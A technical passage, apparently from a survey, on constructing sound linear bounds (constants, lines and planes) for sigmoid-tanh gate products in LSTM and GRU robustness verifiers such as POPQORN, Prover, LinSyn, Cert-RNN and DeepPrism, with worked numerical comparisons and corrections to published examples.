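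For σ(v)·z, each curve consists of at most two straight pieces. The upper curve bends upward at zero, so it never rises above its chord, and the chord is the best upper line. The lower curve bends downward, so its chord is the best lower line. Finding these lines requires no search. If z does not change sign, the chords coincide with the curves.

For σ(v)·tanh(z), the upper curve is still convex to the left of zero and concave to the right, and the kink at zero bends it upward. The construction for a single tanh and its soundness proof therefore still apply. The program only has to use the slope of the right-hand piece, which includes the factor σ(v₊), when it solves for the contact point d.

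On box A the contact point is d = 0.846, and the lines are

0.384z − 0.179 ≤ σ(v)·tanh(z) ≤ 0.384z + 0.179

with a mean gap of 0.36. The lower line mirrors the upper one because tanh is odd and z runs over a symmetric interval. On box B, z stays positive. The upper line is the tangent to 0.731·tanh(z) at z = 1, which is 0.307z + 0.250. The lower line is the chord of 0.269·tanh(z), which is 0.119z + 0.065. The mean gap is 0.37.

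The counterpart of the corner mistake here is to use σ(v₊)·T(z) as the upper curve and σ(v₋)·T(z) as the lower curve for every z. On box A the best lines for these wrong curves are 0.597z + 0.040 and 0.220z − 0.015. They are only 0.05 apart at the centre, which looks far better than 0.36. But at z = −1 the "upper" line is −0.557, although the product reaches −0.205 there when v = −1. The two lines cross at about z = −0.14, and to the left of that the upper line is below the lower one. Checking the order of the lines at both ends of the interval would catch this case, but avoiding the sign cases altogether is more reliable. For each z the upper curve is the larger of σ(v₋)·T(z) and σ(v₊)·T(z), so a line is a sound upper bound exactly when it lies above both curves on the whole interval.

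### Which variable to keep

Neither variable is the better one to keep in general:

| Mean gap | Constants | Line in v | Line in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(v)·tanh(z), box A | 1.11 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| σ(v)·tanh(z), box B | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| σ(v)·z, box A | 1.46 | 1.01 | 0.46 |
| σ(v)·z, box B | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

For σ(v)·tanh(z), the line in z is better on box A and the line in v is better on box B, although v has the same interval in both. On box B, the better choice also depends on the form of the product. As z goes from 0.5 to 1.5, tanh(z) rises by only 0.44, so ignoring z loosens the bounds only slightly. In σ(v)·z, the second factor rises by 1.0 over the same interval, and the line in z is better.

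Most of each gap comes from discarding a variable, and this part has a simple formula. Before the verifier fits any line, the average distance between the upper and lower curves is

discarding z: (T(z₊) − T(z₋)) × the average of σ(v)

discarding v: (σ(v₊) − σ(v₋)) × the average of |T(z)|

For σ(v)·tanh(z), these are 0.76 and 0.20 on box A, and 0.22 and 0.34 on box B. The gate makes little difference on box A because it multiplies a factor that is close to zero over much of the box. Fitting straight lines to the curves then adds between 0.01 and 0.03 in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the line in z on box A, the kink adds 0.16, nearly half of the final gap.

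The two formulas suggest dropping the variable whose factor barely changes across the box, such as a saturated gate or a tanh far from zero. When the two choices are close, the kink can change which is better, so constructing both lines and comparing their heights at the centre is safer. The verifier can do this separately for the upper and the lower bound. With v in [−1, 1] and z in [0.2, 1], the better upper bound for σ(v)·tanh(z) is the line in v and the better lower bound is the line in z. This mixed pair has a mean gap of 0.255, against 0.264 for two lines in z and 0.287 for two lines in v.

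The mean gap does not account for the connection to the input that is lost when the verifier drops a variable. For example, in the forget product σ(yᶠ)·cₜ₋₁, a line in v keeps the dependence on the forget gate but treats the previous cell state as if it could take any value in its interval, whatever the input. Constants drop both connections. A line with a slightly larger gap can therefore give a better certificate if it keeps the variable that affects the class scores more.

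Bounding planes keep both variables, but how much this tightens the bound also depends on the box. For σ(v)·tanh(z), the best planes have a mean gap of about 0.35 on box A, hardly better than the line in z, and about 0.11 on box B, half that of the line in v. The corner rule is not enough to construct these planes, because subtracting a sloped function from the product can move the extremes away from the corners. Ryou and colleagues also have to examine the edges of the box and, for σ(v)·tanh(z), its interior.

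### Operations and storage

An LSTM unit has three gate products per time step. To bound them with constants, the verifier evaluates σ at both ends of three gate intervals and tanh at both ends of two intervals, one for the candidate and one for the new cell state. With the sign table, this takes ten function evaluations and six multiplications.

Lines take more computation than constants because of the bisections. If each search takes thirty steps with one function evaluation per step, the two sigmoid lines for a gate require at most 60 evaluations, or 180 for the three gates. Keeping z instead requires up to 60 evaluations for each of the two products with a tanh and no search for the forget product. Constructing both candidates for all three products takes at most about 300 evaluations per unit and time step. Many intervals need fewer because those on one side of zero need no search.

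A GRU unit also has three products, but only one contains a tanh, and the update gate appears in two of them. Since σ(−y) = 1 − σ(y), the same pair of sigmoid lines can be used for both, so the total drops to about 180 evaluations.

| Bound | Numbers per product | Numbers per unit and step | 32 units, 14 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 2 | 6 | 2,688 |
| Lines | 4 | 12 | 5,376 |
| Planes | 6 | 18 | 8,064 |

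Lines also need a marker that records which variable each one uses, but all three kinds of bound take up little storage, so saving memory is little reason to prefer constants. For the LSTM with 32 units and 14 steps, the limit of 300 evaluations per unit at each step allows at most 134,400 per pass, which is little work for a modern processor. The program can also process all units in a step in parallel.

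### The variants in POPQORN

Ko and colleagues compare all three kinds of bound for LSTMs and call them 2D bounding planes, 1D bounding lines and constants. The main text of their paper gives the constants for σ(v)·z as the product's maximum and minimum over its box, which are the values the corner rule computes. In practice, POPQORN uses sloped planes that it finds by gradient descent.

POPQORN's main text leaves the theorems for the line variant to a supplement. It does not state which variable the lines keep or how they handle a change of sign in z, so the construction above may differ from POPQORN's. Keeping the wrong variable more than doubles the mean gap on box A, and mishandling the sign change makes the bound unsound. Anyone who reuses the variant or compares planes with it should check both details in the code.

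Du and colleagues write that POPQORN approximates the nonlinearities with interval arithmetic and therefore loses the correlation between variables. That description fits the constant variant but not the planes POPQORN uses by default, which keep a slope for each of the two variables.

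## Fitting planes to a gate product by optimization

No formula gives the best bounding planes for a gate product, so verifiers search for them numerically. The best upper plane av + bz + c is the sound one that is lowest at the centre of the box, because it has the smallest mean gap. If v̄ and z̄ are the midpoints of the two intervals, the task is to

minimize a·v̄ + b·z̄ + c

subject to av + bz + c ≥ g(v, z) for every v in [v₋, v₊] and z in [z₋, z₊]

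For the lower plane, the program maximizes the height and reverses the inequality. Ryou and colleagues instead minimize the volume between the plane and the surface. This gives the same planes because the volume under the surface is fixed.

The program solves this problem separately for each gate product. Lin and colleagues object that bounding the nonlinear parts one by one can greatly overestimate the range of the network's outputs.

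The objective and the constraints are linear in a, b and c, but there is one constraint for every point of the box, so there are infinitely many. The problem becomes simpler once the slopes a and b are fixed, because the lowest sound plane with those slopes has

c(a, b) = max of g(v, z) − av − bz over the box

This is the same shift that SLiR uses for lines. A program can again choose the slopes by a rough method, as long as it computes c reliably.

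Poor slopes still make the bound loose. One option that needs little computation is to take the slopes of the tangent plane at the centre and then shift the plane by the exact amount. For σ(v)·tanh(z) on box B (v in [−1, 1], z in [0.5, 1.5]), the mean gap is 0.17 with this method, 0.23 with the better line and 0.11 with the best planes. On box A (both variables in [−1, 1]), the method's mean gap is 0.59, much worse than the 0.36 for a line in z.

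### The limit set by opposite corners

The values of the product at the four corners of the box limit how tight a pair of planes can be. The centre of the box is halfway between any two opposite corners, so a plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at those corners. An upper plane is at least as high as the product at every corner, so its height at the centre is at least the average of the product's values at either pair of opposite corners, and therefore at least the larger of the two averages. Similarly, a lower plane's height at the centre is at most the smaller average.

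For a gate product, the larger average comes from the corners (v₋, z₋) and (v₊, z₊), and the smaller from the other two. Subtracting the smaller from the larger gives a limit that no pair of planes can beat:

mean gap ≥ ½ · (σ(v₊) − σ(v₋)) · (T(z₊) − T(z₋))

For σ(v)·tanh(z) on box A, the right-hand side is ½ · 0.462 · 1.523 = 0.352. The following planes reach it, apart from rounding:

−0.1762 − 0.12v + 0.261z ≤ σ(v)·tanh(z) ≤ 0.1762 + 0.12v + 0.261z

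On box B the limit is 0.102, and the best planes come close to it:

0.2906 + 0.12v + 0.1456(z − 1) ≤ σ(v)·tanh(z) ≤ 0.3968 + 0.18v + 0.18(z − 1)

The lower plane is easy to check by hand. For a fixed v, the product is concave in z when z is positive, so if the plane is below it at z = 0.5 and z = 1.5, it is below it everywhere between. As v increases, the gap between the plane and the product shrinks along the edge z = 0.5 and grows along the edge z = 1.5. The gap is therefore smallest at the corners (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1.5), where the plane touches the surface apart from rounding.

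The upper plane can't reach its corner limit of 0.3930, because it would cut through the surface. By a variant of the corner argument, any two points whose weighted average is the centre also set a lower limit. The points (−1, 0.65) and (0.87, 1.30), with weights of about 0.47 and 0.53, give 0.3967, so the plane above is optimal to within about 0.0001. Its mean gap is 0.106.

| Mean gap | Constants | Better line | Corner limit | Best planes |
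|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(v)·tanh(z), box A | 1.11 | 0.36 | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| σ(v)·tanh(z), box B | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.102 | 0.106 |
| σ(v)·z, box A | 1.46 | 0.46 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| σ(v)·z, box B | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.231 | 0.231 |

In the third row, planes do no better than lines, as is the case for σ(v)·z whenever the interval for z contains zero. The best upper line in z is then the chord from σ(v₋)·z₋ to σ(v₊)·z₊, and its midpoint equals the larger corner average. The midpoint of the lower chord equals the smaller one. So if a cell state can take either sign, replacing lines with optimized planes will not reduce the mean gap of its forget product.

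Planes have a much greater advantage over lines on small boxes away from z = 0. The corner limit is a product of two differences, so shrinking both intervals tenfold makes it about a hundred times smaller. A line's gap shrinks only about tenfold, because the line ignores one variable. With v in [−0.1, 0.1] and z in [0.95, 1.05], the best planes for σ(v)·tanh(z) have a mean gap of about 0.0011, and the better line has a mean gap of 0.021. The planes are about twenty times as tight as the line here, compared with about twice as tight on box B.

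More than one plane can have the smallest mean gap. On box A, the upper plane's slope in v can be anything between about 0.07 and 0.15 if its slope in z changes to match. All these planes have the same height at the centre, but they can lead to different certificates.

### Gradient descent in POPQORN

Ko and colleagues treat the search as a constrained optimization problem and solve it by gradient descent, which changes the coefficients in small steps that each lower the objective. They give the details in an appendix.

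For given slopes a and b, let (v*, z*) be the worst point, where g(v, z) − av − bz is largest. The shifted plane touches the surface there. To lower the plane at the centre (v̄, z̄), a descent step adds a small multiple of v* − v̄ to a and of z* − z̄ to b, which tilts the plane upward towards the worst point. On box B, the tangent slopes at the centre are 0.190 and 0.210. With these slopes, the worst point is about (−1, 0.51) and the shifted plane has height 0.420 at the centre. A step of size 0.01 changes the slopes to 0.180 and 0.205 and lowers the height to 0.407. The minimum height is 0.397.

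The height at the centre is a convex function of the two slopes, so descent cannot get stuck at slopes that are only locally best. Finding the worst point is harder, because g(v, z) − av − bz can have several local maxima. If the program stops at one that is not the global maximum, it computes the wrong shift and the wrong direction for the next step.

Ryou and colleagues describe the problem as having six unknowns: the plane's three coefficients, the two coordinates of a point in the box, and a multiplier that enforces the constraint. They criticize POPQORN's descent as computationally demanding and not guaranteed to converge or find the best plane.

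A common way to enforce soundness during descent is to add a penalty wherever the plane is below the surface. With a smooth penalty, the search stops where the gain from lowering the plane balances the penalty, which leaves the plane slightly too low. POPQORN's main text does not describe a final check for this, and without one the plane might cross the surface. Anyone who reuses POPQORN's planes can rule this out by computing the exact shift described below, which works for planes from any source.

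The method needs two descents per gate product. An LSTM with 32 units and 14 frames has up to 1,344 products, so each trial radius takes up to 2,688 descents. Ko and colleagues took about a day on a server with 16 GPUs to compute bounds for 1,000 samples on LSTMs with 14 frames.

### Sampling and an exact shift in Prover

Prover, the verifier of Ryou and colleagues, replaces the infinitely many constraints with a finite number. It draws random points (vᵢ, zᵢ) from the box, 100 of them in the experiments, and requires the plane to be sound only at those points. For an upper plane, the problem is then to

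minimize the sum of avᵢ + bzᵢ + c − g(vᵢ, zᵢ)

subject to avᵢ + bzᵢ + c ≥ g(vᵢ, zᵢ) for every i

This is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and finitely many linear constraints. It has only three unknowns, and standard software solves it exactly.

The resulting plane may cross the surface between the sample points. Suppose that on box B the sample consists of just the four corners and the centre. One optimal solution is

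0.3930 + 0.2091v + 0.1191(z − 1)

which reaches the corner limit by touching the surface at three corners. Two of these corners lie on the edge v = −1, where the product is concave and bulges above the straight line between them. At z = 0.965 the product is 0.201 and the plane is 0.180, so the plane is 0.021 too low.

To repair this, Prover computes the worst violation exactly. A differentiable function on a closed box takes its largest value either on the boundary or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. Applying the same rule to each edge leaves a short list of candidates. With s = σ(v) and t = tanh(z), these are:

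| Place | Condition | Points, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | none | 4 |
| Edges v = v₋ and v = v₊ | 1 − t² = b/σ(v) | 4 |
| Edges z = z₋ and z = z₊ | s(1 − s) = a/tanh(z) | 4 |
| Interior | s⁴ − (2 + b)s³ + (1 + 2b)s² − bs − a² = 0 | 4 |

The fourth condition combines the two equations for an interior critical point, s(1 − s)t = a and s(1 − t²) = b. Solving the second for t² and substituting into the square of the first gives an equation in s alone. For each root s, v = ln(s/(1 − s)) and z = artanh(t), where t = a/(s(1 − s)).

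Prover evaluates g(v, z) − av − bz at every candidate inside the box and uses the largest value as c. In the example, the first edge condition gives t = 0.746 on the edge v = −1, which is the point z = 0.965 found above. The shift raises the plane's height at the centre from 0.393 to 0.414. With the best lower plane, the mean gap is 0.12, so even five sample points give a much smaller gap than the line's 0.23.

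The interior candidates matter because σ(v)·tanh(z) is not a saddle everywhere. In part of the region where v and z are both positive, the surface is a dome that an upper plane can touch from above. The best upper plane for box B touches it at about (0.87, 1.30). Where v is positive and z is negative, the surface has a matching bowl that a lower plane can touch from below.

The surface σ(v)·z is a saddle everywhere, so no interior point needs checking. The product is linear along the edges with fixed v, which leaves the four corners and the solutions of s(1 − s) = a/z on the other two edges. The paper's summary of this case includes only those solutions, but a program must check the corners too. For example, with a = 0.2 on box B, the equation has no solution on either edge, so the corners alone determine the shift.

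An extra candidate inside the box does no harm, since the product takes that value there. A candidate outside the box can only raise an upper plane more than necessary, but a missing candidate can make the bound unsound. The first edge condition has two roots, t = ±√(1 − b/σ(v)), and the negative one is the easiest candidate to miss. A small safety margin on c covers rounding errors and the limited accuracy of the roots.

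Ryou and colleagues also claim that the method is asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the number of sample points grows, the volume between the plane and the surface comes as close as desired to the minimum, with high probability. The theorem concerns only tightness, because the shift makes the plane sound for any number of points. It also gives no estimate of how close the volume gets with 100 points. One source of error is that the program minimizes the plane's height at the average of the sample points instead of at the centre of the box. With 100 random points, that average typically misses the centre by about 3 percent of the box's width in each direction.

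Prover solves two small linear programs per gate product, or up to 2,688 per pass for the LSTM above, and evaluates at most 16 candidates for each plane. A variant that adjusts the planes to each input fits five candidate planes per bound, so it solves five times as many linear programs.

The paper's worked example is not a safe test case for an implementation, because its lower plane is unsound. For σ(v)·tanh(z) with v in [0.4, 1.6] and z in [−0.79, 0.62], the example gives the lower plane 0.04v + 0.46z + 0.01, which is 0.26 above the product at v = 1.6, z = −0.79. The plane's height at the centre of the box is 0.011, but the product's values at opposite corners limit any sound lower plane to at most −0.109 there. Ryou and colleagues print the same plane in the preprint and the conference version. Their exact shift would have moved it down, so the mistake is in the example, not the method.

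The same approach works for other functions if someone derives the critical points. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) uses Prover's planes for the LSTMs in text-recognition models and derives a similar shift for the quotient x/y with y positive. Shifting the lower plane αx + βy + γ only requires checking the corners and the points y = √(−x/β) on the two edges with fixed x.

### A solver that proves the bound

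*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) removes the need for this derivation. It needs only the definition of the function and the box, so it can also bound LSTMs with unusual gates, such as one that replaces the sigmoid with 1 − e^(−eˣ).

LinSyn also begins with a linear program on sample points, but it places them on a regular grid and minimizes the exact volume under the upper plane, so the objective has no sampling error. Paulsen and Wang also tried minimizing the volume between the plane and the function, as Prover does, and got almost identical results.

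Next, LinSyn estimates the worst violation with L-BFGS-B, a standard local optimizer. The search starts from the sample point with the worst violation and follows the derivatives. Paulsen and Wang report that it usually gets within 10⁻⁸ of the true value, but a local search can't guarantee that. For example, the five-point plane for box B has a violation of 0.021 on the edge v = −1 and a separate local maximum of 0.006 near (0.55, 1.48). A search that starts at the corner (1, 1.5) can stop at the smaller violation, and a plane shifted by only that amount would still be 0.015 too low.

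LinSyn gets the proof from dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers that can include functions such as exp and tanh. dReal searches the box for a point where the shifted upper plane clears the surface by no more than δ, which Paulsen and Wang set to 10⁻⁷. It uses interval arithmetic to bound the clearance over the whole box. If the lower bound is above δ, the box contains no such point. Otherwise dReal splits the box and repeats the test on each part. Ruling out every part proves the plane sound.

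If a part becomes very small and dReal still can't rule it out, dReal returns it as a possible solution. The plane may not actually cross the surface there, because the interval bounds may be too loose. LinSyn then raises the plane by 10⁻⁶ and tries again. To avoid failed attempts, it adds 10⁻⁶ + 2δ to the estimated shift before the first call. These margins are tiny compared with a mean gap of 0.1.

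Without this last step, LinSyn's bound is usually sound but not guaranteed to be. Paulsen and Wang report that the whole process, including this step, typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of bounds. At that rate, the 1,344 products of the LSTM above would take up to 13 seconds per pass if the program handled them one after another. Paulsen and Wang also considered solving for the slopes and the offset together with a nonlinear optimizer, but found this very slow.

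Their one-variable example is another poor test case. For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], it gives the candidate upper line 0.104x + 0.649, which equals 0.805 at the sample point x = 1.5. The sigmoid is 0.818 there, so the line violates one of the linear program's constraints.

For standard LSTMs and GRUs, Prover's candidate list gives the exact shift, apart from rounding, without a solver. A dReal proof is more useful for gates whose critical points nobody has worked out, or for independently checking code that computes the shift from formulas.

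## Planes from formulas, and planes designed as a pair

A verifier can also compute bounding planes from the values of σ and tanh at the ends of their intervals, without searching for slopes. General-purpose libraries do this by splitting the gate product into simpler operations. The verifier Cert-RNN has formulas for the whole product. DeepPrism, the verifier of Lin and colleagues, returns to linear programming but solves for both planes in a single program.

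The examples reuse boxes A and B. Both have v in [−1, 1], with z in [−1, 1] on box A and in [0.5, 1.5] on box B.

### The McCormick inequalities

Write s for σ(v) and t for tanh(z), with s between s₋ and s₊ and t between t₋ and t₊. Since s − s₋ and t − t₋ are never negative, their product isn't either. Multiplying out (s − s₋)(t − t₋) ≥ 0 and leaving only st on the left gives a lower plane for st. The other three pairs of nonnegative differences work the same way:

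| Starting point | Resulting plane |
|---|---|
| (s − s₋)(t − t₋) ≥ 0 | st ≥ t₋s + s₋t − s₋t₋ |
| (s₊ − s)(t₊ − t) ≥ 0 | st ≥ t₊s + s₊t − s₊t₊ |
| (s₊ − s)(t − t₋) ≥ 0 | st ≤ t₋s + s₊t − s₊t₋ |
| (s − s₋)(t₊ − t) ≥ 0 | st ≤ t₊s + s₋t − s₋t₊ |

These are the McCormick inequalities, and they hold whatever the signs of the four bounds on s and t. The two lower planes meet at the centre of the box for s and t, as do the two upper planes. The gap there is ½(s₊ − s₋)(t₊ − t₋), the smallest that any pair of planes can have at the centre while satisfying the bounds at the corners. For a plain product of two variables, no fitted planes can have a smaller mean gap.

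Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a sound lower plane with the same mean gap. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) uses these averages to adjust the slopes, because minimizing the gap at one multiplication does not guarantee the best bounds on the network's output.

### Substituting lines for the two factors

The verifier needs planes in v and z, so it replaces s and t with lines. For a lower plane, no replacement may increase the right-hand side, so the verifier replaces each factor with its lower line if the coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. For an upper plane, it does the reverse.

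The coefficient of t is always positive because it is a value of the sigmoid. The coefficient of s is t₋ or t₊, either of which can be negative. On box A, the first lower plane contains the term t₋s with t₋ = −0.762, so s must be replaced by the sigmoid's upper line. With the lower line, the plane would be 0.007 above the product at v = −1, z = 1. The violation is small because the sigmoid's two lines nearly coincide on this interval, so a test on random points could easily miss it.

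On box B all the coefficients are positive. With the least-area lines for σ and tanh, the better plane on each side gives

0.2884 + 0.1089v + 0.1191(z − 1) ≤ σ(v)·tanh(z) ≤ 0.4182 + 0.2133v + 0.1129(z − 1)

The mean gap is 0.130, compared with 0.106 for the best planes. The other upper plane has height 0.452 at the centre, so a program should compute both and compare them.

The loss is easy to calculate. Each composed plane starts from the corner limit and adds the errors of the two lines, each multiplied by the size of its coefficient. A line's error is the distance at the interval's midpoint between the line and the average of the function's two end values. For the upper plane on box B, this gives

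0.393 + 0.905 × 0.0046 + 0.269 × 0.078 = 0.418

Most of the loss comes from tanh, which curves strongly between 0.5 and 1.5. The composed planes already touch the surface, so they can only be tightened by changing their slopes. Composition sets the slope in v without accounting for how the surface bends in z, while a direct fit can adjust both slopes together. Since every composed plane is a sound plane for the gate product, the best direct plane is at least as tight.

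On box A, composition gives a mean gap of 0.39, and even the single line in z is tighter, at 0.36. Composition is nearly as tight as the best planes on the forget product σ(v)·z, where only the sigmoid needs a line. Its mean gaps are 0.47 on box A and 0.236 on box B, compared with 0.46 and 0.231 for the best planes. A verifier can therefore use composition for the forget product and fit planes only for the products that contain a tanh.

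### How general libraries treat the product

The library auto_LiRPA, named for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, computes linear bounds for networks written in PyTorch. According to its documentation, users define only the ordinary computation, and the library derives the bounds by going through the graph of operations. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the principle as relaxing each operation separately and then composing the results.

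*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), the paper behind the library, treats multiplication as a nonlinear function of two variables and bounds it by planes in both. Activation functions are separate operations. In an LSTM cell written with standard PyTorch operations, each σ(v)·tanh(z) is therefore a sigmoid, a tanh and a multiplication, and its bounds are composed from the bounds on those three operations. To get tighter planes, a user would have to define the gate product as a single operation and supply its relaxation.

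The tightness of McCormick planes also depends on the limits used for s and t. A linear bound on tanh can overshoot the function's true range, and planes built from these wider limits are looser. Taking the limits directly from σ and tanh at the ends of their intervals avoids this.

### Why a zonotope needs parallel planes

Cert-RNN represents the possible values inside the network by a zonotope. Each quantity is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

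α₀ + α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … , with every eᵢ between −1 and 1

Different quantities share the same symbols, which records how they vary together. If h = 0.5 + 0.3e₁, then h − h is zero because the e₁ terms cancel. Interval arithmetic keeps only the range [0.2, 0.8] for h, so it bounds the difference by [−0.6, 0.6]. For an l∞ ball, each input entry that can change gets its own symbol, with the radius as its weight. Matrix multiplications and additions are exact.

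A nonlinear function adds a new symbol for its approximation error. If the lower and upper planes are Av + Bz + C₁ and Av + Bz + C₂, the output is

Av + Bz + (C₁ + C₂)/2 + ((C₂ − C₁)/2)·e_new

As e_new goes from −1 to 1, the output moves from the lower plane to the upper one. The weight of e_new is a fixed number, so the planes must be the same distance apart everywhere in the box, which makes them parallel.

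An implementation needs the term (C₁ + C₂)/2, which Du and colleagues omit from both their general formula and a worked example with two outputs. The example puts the second output in [0.988, 1.370], but at the unperturbed input this output is tanh(3) + 1 = 1.995. Restoring the term changes the intervals to [−1.536, 0] for the first output and [1.762, 2.143] for the second. The second output is still larger, so the example's conclusion holds.

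### Cert-RNN's formulas

The coarse version, Cert-RNN-Pre, composes three relaxations. For the multiplication it uses the planes

½(t₋ + t₊)·s + ½(s₋ + s₊)·t + constant

In this pair, the lower plane is the average of the two lower McCormick planes, and the upper plane is the average of the two upper ones. Averaging makes them parallel without widening the gap. Du and colleagues reject this version for their main method, arguing that it triples the error of σ(v)·tanh(z) and doubles that of σ(v)·z. It does triple the number of error terms for σ(v)·tanh(z), but the terms differ in size. On box B, the multiplication contributes 0.102 to the mean gap, the tanh 0.039 and the sigmoid 0.010. The total, 0.151, is about one and a half times the multiplication's contribution.

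The main version bounds σ(v)·tanh(z) in one step. It widens the zonotope for v and z to a rectangle and chooses a formula according to the signs of the two intervals:

| | v₋ ≥ 0 | v₊ ≤ 0 | v changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₋ ≥ 0 | diagonal slopes | five candidate pairs | slopes of two edges |
| z changes sign | line in z | line in z | line in z |
| z₊ ≤ 0 | mirror image of the top row | mirror image | mirror image |

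The mirror images work because changing the sign of z only changes the sign of the product. The slope in v is zero throughout the middle row, so Cert-RNN's planes there reduce to parallel lines in z. On box A these lines are 0.381z ± 0.182. Their mean gap is 0.363, close to the 0.358 of the best lines in z.

The diagonal slopes come from the two lines in space that join opposite corners of the surface. A plane parallel to both has

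A = (s₊ − s₋)(t₊ + t₋) / (2(v₊ − v₋))

B = (s₊ + s₋)(t₊ − t₋) / (2(z₊ − z₋))

When v and z are both nonnegative, Du and colleagues place the lower plane through the corners (v₋, z₊) and (v₊, z₋), which is sound. Their upper plane is tangent to the surface at the point where the slopes are A and B. They justify this by saying the surface is concave, but it is concave only in part of that region. With v and z both in [0, 1], the point is about (0.14, 0.37), where the surface is a saddle. The resulting plane, 0.088v + 0.469z + 0.004, is 0.022 below the product at v = 1, z = 0.69. The constant has to be 0.026 for the plane to be sound.

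The formula for box B takes A from the edge z = z₋ and B from the edge v = v₋, where the product rises most slowly. The paper's table also appears to swap C₁ and C₂, since the accompanying proof uses them the other way round. Even with the right constants, the mean gap is 0.208, compared with 0.151 for the coarse version that the direct formula was supposed to improve on. If the coarse version takes its limits for s and t from the zonotope instead of the functions, its gap rises to about 0.17, still below 0.208.

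A simpler rule is to use the diagonal slopes on every box and calculate both constants exactly. Prover's list of candidate points supplies the largest and smallest values of g(v, z) − Av − Bz, so one pass over the list gives C₂ and C₁. On box B the result is

0.2906 ≤ σ(v)·tanh(z) − 0.158v − 0.2215(z − 1) ≤ 0.4072

apart from rounding. The mean gap of 0.117 is only 0.011 above that of the best planes, and the program has no linear program to solve. On box A the slope in v comes out as zero, and the result is Cert-RNN's own pair of lines.

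### The forget product in Cert-RNN

For σ(v)·z with z of either sign, Cert-RNN again uses parallel lines in z. It takes the smaller of the slopes of the two chords that would be best separately. The lines are sound, but their mean gap is

(s₊ − s₋) · max(|z₋|, z₊)

This matches the best possible value only if z₋ = −z₊. With v in [−1, 1] and z in [−0.5, 1.5], the gap is 0.69, compared with 0.46 for two separate lines. The larger gap comes from setting the slope in v to zero rather than from parallelism alone, since composition with parallel planes that keep this slope has a mean gap of 0.47. A cell state whose interval is not centred on zero will often cause this loss.

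When z keeps its sign, the slopes printed in the paper contain tanh although the product does not, so they seem to be copied from the other table. On box B, they give a mean gap of 1.13 even with exact constant terms, which is worse than the 0.96 that constant bounds give. The diagonal slopes for this product are (s₊ − s₋)(z₊ + z₋)/(2(v₊ − v₋)) for v and (s₊ + s₋)/2 for z, and they give the minimum mean gap of 0.231.

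### Does POPQORN lose the correlations?

Du and colleagues say that POPQORN relies on interval arithmetic and loses correlations, but elsewhere in their paper they describe it as a method that propagates linear bounds.

The derivation by Ko and colleagues supports the second description. It starts from a class score and replaces σ(yᵒ)·tanh(c) with a plane in yᵒ and c, taking the upper or the lower plane according to the sign of the weight in front. Then it writes out c and replaces the forget and input products with planes in the same way. At the end, the input x appears in four places, through the output gate, the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. POPQORN adds the four coefficients before it applies the perturbation:

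ε · ‖w_output + w_forget + w_input + w_candidate‖_q

Interval arithmetic would bound each gate separately and add four norms instead of taking the norm of one sum. If x is a single number and the coefficients are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, POPQORN's bound allows for a change of 0.2ε, while separate intervals allow for 0.8ε. POPQORN's figure is smaller because the coefficients partly cancel in the sum, and this cancellation is the correlation that Du and colleagues say POPQORN discards.

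POPQORN uses intervals to set the box for each product. This box contains combinations of v and z that no input can produce, but Cert-RNN also uses a box at this step. Whenever z changes sign, Cert-RNN also drops the direct dependence on the gate, which POPQORN's planes can keep. Any difference in tightness between the two must therefore have another cause, such as the quality of POPQORN's numerical fit.

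### Both planes in one program

Lin and colleagues object that Prover fits each plane without regard to the other. They choose the two planes so that the solid between them, a truncated rectangular prism enclosed by the four vertical sides of the box, has both a small volume and a small surface area.

Like the volume, the combined area of the four sides depends only on the distance between the planes at the centre, but the top and bottom faces grow as the planes tilt. Since their area is not a linear function of the slopes, DeepPrism replaces it with the differences in height between each plane's corners and its centre. The objective is to minimize

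α · (upper height − lower height at the centre) + (1 − α) · (sum of the eight absolute differences)

with α = 0.674. A linear program can handle an absolute value by introducing an extra variable that is at least as large as the expression and its negative. As in Prover, the constraints apply at sample points, and a final shift makes the planes sound.

The program has six unknown coefficients, three for each plane, but no constraint or term in the objective involves both planes, so solving for them together gives the same answer as solving for each one alone. Without the area term, the problem still splits this way, and its solution is the pair of best planes from the previous section. DeepPrism criticizes separate fitting, but its planes differ from that pair because the area term penalizes tilt, not because they are fitted together.

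For a plane with slopes a and b, the four differences in height add up to 2M, where

M = max(|a|·(v₊ − v₋), |b|·(z₊ − z₋))

From the centre to a corner, the plane rises by at most M. An upper plane must reach the product's largest value, g_max, at one of the corners, so its height at the centre is at least g_max − M. Its share of the objective is then at least

α(g_max − M) + 2(1 − α)M = α·g_max + (2 − 3α)M

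If α is below 2/3, the last term is positive for any tilted plane, and the best choice is the constant g_max. The same argument applies to the lower plane. Lin and colleagues tried values of α in steps of 0.001 and kept 0.674, which gave the best average verification result. This is just above 2/3, the value below which DeepPrism's planes become constants.

At 0.674 the planes tilt, but less than the planes with the smallest mean gap. Solving the published objective with exact constraints gives the mean gaps below.

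| Mean gap for σ(v)·tanh(z) | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1.11 | 0.54 |
| DeepPrism's objective | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Cert-RNN-Pre | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| McCormick with separate lines | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Cert-RNN | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Better line in one variable | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Diagonal slopes, exact constants | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Best planes | 0.35 | 0.11 |

By this measure DeepPrism is looser than a single line on both boxes, but Lin and colleagues report that it certifies more inputs than Prover. One possible reason is that flatter planes overshoot less at the corners. On box B the product ranges over [0.124, 0.662]. DeepPrism's planes stay within that range to three decimals, while the best planes extend to [0.098, 0.667]. Such an overshoot can widen the interval for the next cell state.

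## Carrying the bounds back through the time steps

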